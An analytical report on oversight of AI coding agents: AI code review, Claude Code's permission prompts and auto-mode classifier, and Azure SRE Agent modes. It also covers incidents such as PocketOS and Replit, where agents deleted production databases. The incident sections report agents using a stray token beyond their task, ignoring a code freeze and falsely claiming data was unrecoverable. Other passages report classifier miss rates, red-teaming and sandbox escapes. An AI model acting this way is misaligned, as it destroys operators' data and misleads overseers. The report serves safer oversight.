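The agent's behaviour changed after an upgrade, although its permissions stayed the same. The Claude Code team's tests for new models might not have revealed this, because they are built from past bugs and measure whether a model detects faulty code, not whether it recruits another agent.

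### Many reviewers, one model

Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers work better than one general reviewer, partly because they don't share biases and blind spots. Paddo objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. An extra reviewer, human or AI, adds less if it misses the same bugs as the others, and Anthropic has not published any measurement of how often its reviewers do.

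paddo's own logs contain 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the system could count twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

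These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and engineers or agents had added code to some changes between the two reviews. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Paddo's separate benchmark suggests it might not have found them all. In four attempts at one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests every time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon always passed them. A company that reviews code with the model that wrote it could cheaply test whether a different model finds bugs the first one missed, by sending that model a random sample of approved changes and having people check the findings.

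More rounds of AI review are not always better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the pull request. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### Testing reviewers on past incidents

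According to Clinton, Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, its chatbot service. That would be an improvement, since all of these bugs got past the checks in place at the time. But past incidents, like the data behind Meta's risk score, don't include the bugs that human reviewers caught, and the AI might have missed those. The figure is therefore better evidence for adding AI review to human review than for replacing human review with AI.

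The test is also retrospective. Anthropic's reviewers have access to records of past incidents, and the Claude Code team improves its reviewer after each incident. If the team tested the reviewers on incidents that had already shaped them, the result would overstate how many new bugs they would catch. A fairer test would use only incidents that happened after the team stopped changing the reviewers.

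Clinton also reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The increase shows that pull requests get more attention than they did, but not how many of the comments were right or how many incidents they prevented.

Wang reports a measure closer to actual harm, the share of merged pull requests that the team had to reverse. From June to September 2026, this share fell by more than 40% for Claude Code, while the number of merged pull requests more than doubled. The number of reversals may still have grown. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. A limit on the failure rate, such as the one the team sets itself, allows total damage to rise with the number of changes.

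Better review may not be the main reason for the fall. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so the model that wrote most of the code was probably improving too. Making smaller changes, or repairing faulty changes more often instead of reversing them, would also have lowered the figures.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the tools. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that its review product would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". On 23 November, the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents, one of which can approve pull requests under a customer's policy. GitHub had allowed Copilot to do so in September, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026). Anthropic has not published the boundaries of its tiers or the failure rate in each,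 so outsiders cannot tell whether changes that nobody reads are as safe as the company believes.

### Automatic approval at Intercom and elsewhere

Clinton cites Intercom, which sells customer-service software, as another company with good results. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, AI evaluates 60% of the company's pull requests and approves 19.2% of all pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check the description of the problem, the logic, the safety of the change and whether the code does what its author intended. The system does not approve large changes, which gives engineers a reason to split them up. Any engineer can still ask for a human review.

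In a test on old pull requests, Intercom's AI flagged a change to one line of text. Engineers first thought the flag was a mistake, but the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and did not have to reverse any of them. This is weak evidence because Intercom's AI-written backend code has a reversal rate of 0.53%, so a batch of 100 would have a 59% chance of containing no reversals, regardless of who approved it. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 changes went from Claude to production without a human reviewer.

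Intercom also compares the 0.53% with a rate of 5.39% for human-written backend code. This compares code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. Agents drive more than 93% of the company's pull requests and AI approves about 19%, so people must still approve roughly four in five of the agents' changes. The few changes that engineers write themselves may also be the difficult ones.

Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. This is encouraging for the company's whole effort to raise productivity, of which automatic approval was one part. Intercom says most of its largest outages did not come from changes to product code, so reviewing pull requests could not have prevented them. The company has continued to expand automatic approval, according to DX's *doubling productivity of your engineering team using ai*.

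Customer.io, which sells marketing software, reports that it had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests and that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes (Bates, *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*). The safety record is hard to interpret, because at the rate of serious incidents in Meta's 2023 test, 500 ordinary changes would have a 43% chance of causing none. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, has used up to seven specialized AI reviewers on tens of thousands of changes. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are, and the system can approve a clean change or block a dangerous one.

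Automatic approval also has to satisfy auditors, who expect evidence that somebody checked each change. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding the system, and it records the review comments, test results and approval decision for every change that AI approves. Auditors can use these records to confirm that the company followed its process, but the records do not measure how often the AI approves a harmful change.

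## Claude Code: replacing approval prompts with a classifier

Code review comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database while it works, so Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts for individual actions. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network.

An approval prompt shows the command, such as `npm test`, with a short description such as "Run the test suite". According to Anthropic, the user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked about it again, or refuse. Many prompts now also offer a switch to auto mode, in which a second language model acts as a classifier and decides whether each action may run.

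Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company expected prompts to work because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users approved about 93% of prompts. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

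### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, as with the British advisory boards that approved 93% of major changes. Most prompts are for routine commands, and a developer who approves 97 of 100 and refuses three may have judged them all correctly. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% does not prove that attention fell either, because newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions.

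Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wore people out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in people's reviews of code written by agents. It reports that reviewers approved more over time and commented 28% less, and that those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper argues that reviewers who had merely learned to trust a reliable agent would have kept inspecting its work as closely. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so the fall in comments does not prove that they inspected the code less closely.

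Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one type of action without close review. For some, that type may have been harmless, such as reading files. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved without close review more often than the rest. They may use agents more and so hear of more incidents, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings alone to make people read prompts.

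### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

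Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the human testers would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

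Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure. Even early in a session, they did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer does when fully tired. Anthropic had earlier cut the number of prompts by 84% with a sandbox. Fewer prompts might keep reviewers near their early rate, but they would still approve about five out of six clearly dangerous commands.

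The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were using a test environment instead of their own code and may have assumed that nothing they approved could hurt anyone. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The 89% alone doesn't show that the classifier can tell dangerous commands from routine ones, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. If that rate still holds, auto mode does distinguish between the two.

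People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

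The two experiments tested human review under different conditions. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, had no code to write, and saw an unwanted action in more than a third of their prompts, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw only one unwanted action among dozens of routine requests. Human review of actions can evidently do much better than 13.6%, but a coding session has few of the conditions that helped Yan's participants.

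In another of Yan's groups, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Auto mode avoids this weakness because it normally returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

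### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. It found harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

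These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. If the systems had flagged 400 of 10,000 manual sessions and 1,050 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the percentages would give about 25 seriously harmful sessions in each group, and the two modes would be equally safe. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

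Users also chose their own mode, and those with the most dangerous work had good reason to choose manual approval. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that he switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each action by hand. An agent editing a web page in auto mode cannot delete production rows if it has no access to them, so part of the gap may come from differences in the work rather than the method of approval.

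However, Claude runs for longer without interruption in auto mode, so a session may contain more actions and more chances of harm. If so, a per-action comparison would favour auto mode more than the published comparison does. Anthropic could learn more by randomly assigning willing users a starting mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions.

### What auto mode allows in each environment

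In August, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Auto mode gives the agent the most freedom in the folder where it is working. The agent can read and search without a check. Most edits to project files also need no check, because people can inspect and reverse them later through version control. The classifier examines shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere on the machine and use of outside services, unless the user has already approved that narrow type of command.

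| Action | Default treatment in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Read files or search the code | Runs without a check |
| Edit most files in the project folder | Runs without a check |
| Push ordinary work to the project's own repository | Classifier normally allows it |
| Write to a company storage bucket that nobody has listed as trusted | Classifier blocks it |
| Deploy to production or migrate a production database | Classifier blocks it unless the user specifically requested it |
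| Send secrets or private code to an outsider | Classifier always blocks it |

According to Anthropic's documentation, including *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also blocks the agent by default from destroying cloud infrastructure, switching production features on or off, and merging a pull request that no person has approved.

Production deployments and migrations get this treatment because they can affect other people before anybody has reviewed the result. Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations against a production database. An agent may do this without being hostile, either because it exceeds its instructions in trying to help or because it misjudges how much a change will affect, for example by believing that a shared system exists only for testing. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not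 the agent's explanations, so the agent's arguments that a system is safe to change do not influence it.

A user can clear most blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a branch's shared history if the user directly asks it to, but not if the user only says "Clean up the repo." The block on production deployments therefore requires a person to decide to deploy, but that person can be the user running the agent. A company that needs segregation of duties still has to enforce it in its deployment pipeline.

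### How administrators widen the trusted area

By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote copies of its repository that existed when the session began. A company's other repositories, storage and internal websites count as external. Anthropic advises administrators to start by listing the main internal services and the places where developers store code, then add trusted domains and storage. Administrators write these entries in ordinary sentences, as they might describe the company's systems to a new engineer.

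Administrators can also name the systems that count as production. Until they do, the classifier relies on broad clues, including the word "prod" in a name, so its protection depends partly on how well the labels match the stakes. Administrators can require human approval for chosen actions even in auto mode, and they can prohibit others outright. Claude Code applies these prohibitions before consulting the classifier, and developers cannot override them.

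The classifier ignores its own settings if they come from inside a project's repository. Otherwise, someone could publish a repository with settings that make the classifier treat that repository as trusted.

Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied far more between developers than between activities. Without central settings, an agent's autonomy on a given system may depend mostly on who started it.

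Each addition to the trusted area reduces interruptions but increases what an agent can do unobserved. After a security failure in another product, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function that anyone can reach through it. An administrator who lists "our cloud storage" as trusted may intend to let agents save test results, but the same entry could cover customer backups, so naming one bucket is safer. Auto mode only decides whether an action should run, so it does not make up for credentials that grant too much access, as in the PocketOS case.

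### Azure SRE Agent: a mode for each kind of incident

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that run on Azure, the company's cloud platform. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) It has two main modes. In review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting a slow application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomous mode for incidents in staging and development.

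Here the team chooses the mode in advance for each incident response plan or scheduled task, whereas Claude Code's classifier judges each action as it comes. Choosing in advance makes the rule predictable, and administrators see only the prompts they asked for. But it relies more heavily on the environment's name. If an autonomous repair in staging touches a database that production also uses, the mode does not check that action. Only the agent's permissions can stop it, and Microsoft notes that the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool.

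The agent-wide setting starts as review mode, but it applies only when a plan or task has no mode of its own, and new plans and tasks default to autonomous. If a team writes a plan for production incidents and keeps that default, the plan runs autonomously, which is the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails without approval unless the team adds other controls.

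Microsoft advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the types of action they "consistently approve" to autonomous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, concludes that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. Even 20 careful approvals in a row would show only that the rate of bad proposals is probably below 15%, by the 3/n sampling rule. Teams should also check the outcome of each action, since an approved restart may still have failed or caused an outage.

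### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and describes what it intends to do, and it normally cannot edit anything until the user accepts. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve the plan but review each edit, or ask for more planning.

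A developer may not know whether one command in a long series is sensible, but can see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the task or intends to rewrite a component that another team owns. According to Wu and colleagues, developers interrupt agents over similar problems, such as misreading the task, choosing a poor approach or changing more than the developer asked. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more.

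Developers also make better use of a fixed amount of review time when they spend it on larger decisions. A developer who gives five seconds to each of 100 prompts in a session spends more than eight minutes on them, which is long enough to read a short plan closely and ask about its riskiest step.

However, the 39% rejection rate does not show that people catch 13 times as many dangers in plans. "Keep planning" counts as a rejection even if the user only wants to rename a function. People who choose plan mode may also be those who want to discuss the work. A fair test would plant the same dangerous step in some plans and some permission prompts, then count how often people noticed it in each.

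Yan's experiment suggests that giving people fewer decisions doesn't automatically lead to better ones. A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or decide each time. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose to decide each time for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected.

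A plan also leaves out details that matter. "Remove the old test records" may be a sound step even if the command that carries it out names the wrong database. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Approving a plan therefore cannot replace checks on actions. Plan approval is suited to choosing an approach, and a team can add a second human decision just before any step it cannot undo. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

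Some of Anthropic's customers already decide what to review based on the possible consequences. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all of his coding but checks each comment Claude writes on a colleague's pull request before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from Anthropic's marketing, but the choices make sense because people can't reliably unsend messages.

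### What the classifier misses

Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the main comparisons between auto mode and manual approval, but it brought in outsiders for other tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% across the examples Apollo shared and others it withheld. In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved this problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

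The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. Before the August test, Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute this higher rate to a workload very different from Anthropic's.

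The August test used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% is not the chance of stopping whatever might go wrong in production. Ambiguous commands are harder to judge, for people as well. Anthropic wrote that the earlier version of auto mode was arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully reviews every action. No published test compares the current classifier with such a person.

Agents that do more work also have more opportunities to cause harm. In the August figures, testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands for auto mode to let through the same number. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which is far below an eightfold increase. But a company that uses auto mode to run dozens of agents overnight could approach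 that level, especially if the classifier does worse on the company's real work than it did in the test.

### People who stop reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation as a machine does more of the task, but still has to take over when the machine fails. Auto mode has the same weakness. When it blocks an agent repeatedly, it hands the session back to a developer who may not have read a command for hours and must now judge the cases the agent could not resolve.

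The evidence about agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI, but this is one person's impression and concerns writing code. Permission prompts are also unlikely to have maintained anyone's skills if people approved 97% of them and missed most of the dangerous ones. Developers may lose more skill when they stop reading the agent's code and diagnosing its failures.

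Careless approval can also affect the agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if an AI developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains models on them, the models may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. A team that moves its attention from actions to plans would then be relying on plans that training had made harder to question.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, take turns at oversight and stop before they tire. Like Reid and colleagues, they suggest planting known errors. A company could do this by sending fake prompts that run nothing, as in Anthropic's test, to the few people who still approve production actions. This would give them practice at refusing and show the company how reliable their approvals are. But it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who expect missed errors to count against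 them may start refusing sound actions.

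## PocketOS: how a staging task deleted production data

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on a staging task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

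### The deletion and the recovery

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a system expected a different key or password. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a disk that holds an application's data. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent's single request deleted the production database in nine seconds.

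Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but its payment system kept billing them.

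The agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April, though some sources give other dates. Crane wrote on Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and that 23 April was the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday 26 April the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday, but Leib seems to have counted from Crane's post. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives 27 April, which is probably the date of the press coverage.

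Leib reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. The copy of his announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is dated Monday, perhaps because it was already Monday in Europe when he posted it.

The OECD entry describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, but it did not recover the missing three months of data until Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

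### Where the accounts differ

Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane report the same command, and both say that the token was left on a local machine and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. They disagree about the backups and other aspects of the token.

Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation's warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a fire. The recovery shows that a recent copy survived somewhere, but Crane could not reach it himself. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could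 recover the data. A company in his position should treat a backup it cannot restore as missing.

Crane claims that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. Crane's token had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

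Both may be partly right. A token that worked only in staging would have saved the database, but Crane wanted this one to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service, so he may have needed a token that worked in production. A safe token would have been able to change domains and nothing else. Abdelwahab describes such narrow permissions only for outside applications that log in on a user's behalf. After the incident, a customer was still asking for "scoped API keys" in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum.

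Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop actions that might destroy production environments, but he does not report whether he had set the agent to ask before running commands. That setting matters because the agent runs a destructive command without confirmation if the user has turned on automatic running or put that command on an approved list, according to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different deletion.

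Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many headlines called this a confession. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it describes the actual cause, so the reply is weak evidence of the agent's reasons. But the rules it listed match Cursor's published instructions and the ones Crane's team had written for the project, which is better evidence that the agent deleted the volume despite having instructions against destructive actions.

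Newer models may cross such boundaries less often. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### What would have stopped it

The agent deleted PocketOS's database without proposing a code change or releasing anything, so requiring two people to approve every pull request and production release would not have stopped it. A person could have intervened only by reviewing the agent's actions as it worked.

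| Step | What could have stopped it | Would anyone have consulted a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent meets the credential mismatch | An instruction to stop and report | Only if the agent followed the instruction |
| Agent finds the token | A sandbox that hides unrelated files; no long-lived tokens on the machine | Probably not, because coding agents usually read files freely |
| Token covers the whole account | A token that can only manage domains | Crane made this choice himself when he created the token |
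| Agent sends the deletion request | A firewall that blocks Railway; an approval prompt | Yes, if Crane had set Cursor to ask before each command |
| Railway receives the request | A delay before deletion; a confirmation the agent cannot give | No, Railway deleted the volume at once |
| Backups become unavailable | A copy in an account the token cannot reach | No |

An approval prompt might not have helped much. The command included the word "volumeDelete", which should worry a careful reader, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits that didn't indicate production. Someone who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have assumed the volume was a staging one, as the agent apparently did. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

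The delay would have been more reliable. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so if the delay had also applied to the API, he could have undone the deletion himself before the weekend. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. In terms of the rule for dividing review hours, this change leaves the probability of a bad deletion the same but greatly reduces the loss, without using any reviewer time. The delay works only for deletions, and only if somebody notices in time. If an agent had used the same token to copy customer data to a public website, no grace period could have reversed the damage.

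Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the account's owner. This would put a human decision where the stakes are highest, and the requests would be rare enough to avoid approval fatigue if the service asks only about irreversible actions. The message should name the environment and describe what the volume holds, because an owner asked to confirm the deletion of "3d2c42fb" would know no more than the agent about what was being deleted.

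Railway also wants agents to connect through its own server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and asks the user to choose which projects the agent can reach. That would remove the forgotten token from the disk. An agent can still delete the wrong data if one of the server's tools can delete data, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools.

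These repairs protect only Railway's customers. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production system for a test system and destroyed its database. This time the backups saved only part of the data.

### Replit: one database for building and for live use

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent caused a similar loss without having to find a token. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, which lets people create software by describing it to an AI agent. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

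Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the agent still had permission to alter the database. SaaStr found that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent ran its destructive commands after some queries unexpectedly returned no data.

The underlying fault was that Replit used a single database for development and for the live application. SaaStr admits that this possibility had never occurred to its team. Lemkin believed he was working in a development environment. That was true of the code, but every command that touched data ran in production.

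TechTarget also reports that the agent then said it was impossible to restore an earlier version. This was false, and SaaStr eventually recovered the data. An agent's account of the damage is a poor guide to what to do next, so whoever responds should check the backups directly or call the provider. If a company believes the agent, it might start rebuilding by hand and overwrite recoverable data.

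On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and production databases automatically. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported soon afterwards that the separation was in beta testing, that Replit was also working on staging environments, and that Lemkin would receive compensation. Replit says in its 2026 documentation that a published application gets its own production database, though for some older databases the user has to turn this on in the publishing settings.

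Separate databases would have prevented this deletion, but an agent's changes in development can still reach production. When a user publishes an application, Replit applies changes in the development database's structure, such as new or altered columns, to the production database. If an agent drops a column in development because the test data does not use it, publishing could drop the same column in production and delete the customer data in it. However, a person now decides when to publish and can review the changes first.

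### Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to executives' email

Test systems gave access to production long before AI agents worked in them. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, its name for a hacking group backed by the Russian state, had read the email of some of the company's senior leaders and of staff in its security and legal teams.

The intrusion began in late November 2023 in an old test tenant, a separate set of accounts and applications that Microsoft did not use for production. The attackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into one that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. They then took over an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to get into employees' mailboxes. Microsoft detected them on 12 January, about seven weeks after they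 got in.

The tenant was as sensitive as the corporate email system because of one permission that nobody had withdrawn. Its label suggested low stakes, however, so a team that divided its attention by environment would have put it near the bottom of the list.

Code review and release approval would not have revealed this either. The best time for a human check was when somebody gave a test application access to corporate systems, just as at PocketOS it was when Crane created the token. Organizations grant such access far less often than they change code, and each grant can last for years, so a few minutes spent reviewing one may be more useful than the same time spent on another pull request. Teams should also review old grants periodically, since the person who made them may have left and the test may have ended.

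### Six routes from staging to production

An agent that already has production access, as Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly had before an outage, can damage production directly. An agent confined to staging can reach production only by one of the following routes.

| Route | How it works | Documented case | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | A key stored within reach of staging also opens production | PocketOS, 2026 | Separate, narrow, short-lived keys |
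| Shared account, volume or backup | Both environments depend on the same resource | Replit, 2025 | Separate accounts, with backups in a third |
| Copied production data | Staging holds real people's records | Digi, 2018–2019 | Invented or masked data, with a deletion date |
| Live outside services | A test sends real messages or moves real money | HBO Max, 2021 | Test modes, and a block on outgoing messages |
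| Approved artifacts | Something built or altered before release runs later in production | SolarWinds, 2020 | Verified builds and staged rollout |
| Identities valid in both | Production trusts an account or application from the test system | Midnight Blizzard, 2023–2024 | Separate identities, and regular removal of old access |

Shared credentials and shared identities are easy to confuse because both let a test system into production. The team can deal with a stray credential by deleting the file and revoking the key, but a shared identity may have no file to find. Its permission is recorded in the production system, so someone has to look for it there.

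A credential can give more access than its owners intend. In October 2026, an attacker escaped from the isolated space in which Railway builds customers' software and obtained a credential that its build servers use. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, for example to store finished software. But an internal system that schedules build tasks also accepted it, and the attacker used it to read records of other builds, including some passwords and keys. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's own source code, which helped the attacker find further ways in.

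The attacker eventually decrypted some customers' stored settings and secrets in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. This breach gives a reason to doubt any list of what a credential is "for", even though neither a staging environment nor a careless agent caused it. A security team can find out what a credential gives access to by trying it on every internal system and recording which ones accept it.

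Copied data can cause harm even when the production system is unaffected, as it did when an outsider reached Digi's forgotten test database. Blocking network access between staging and production is therefore not enough if staging contains real records.

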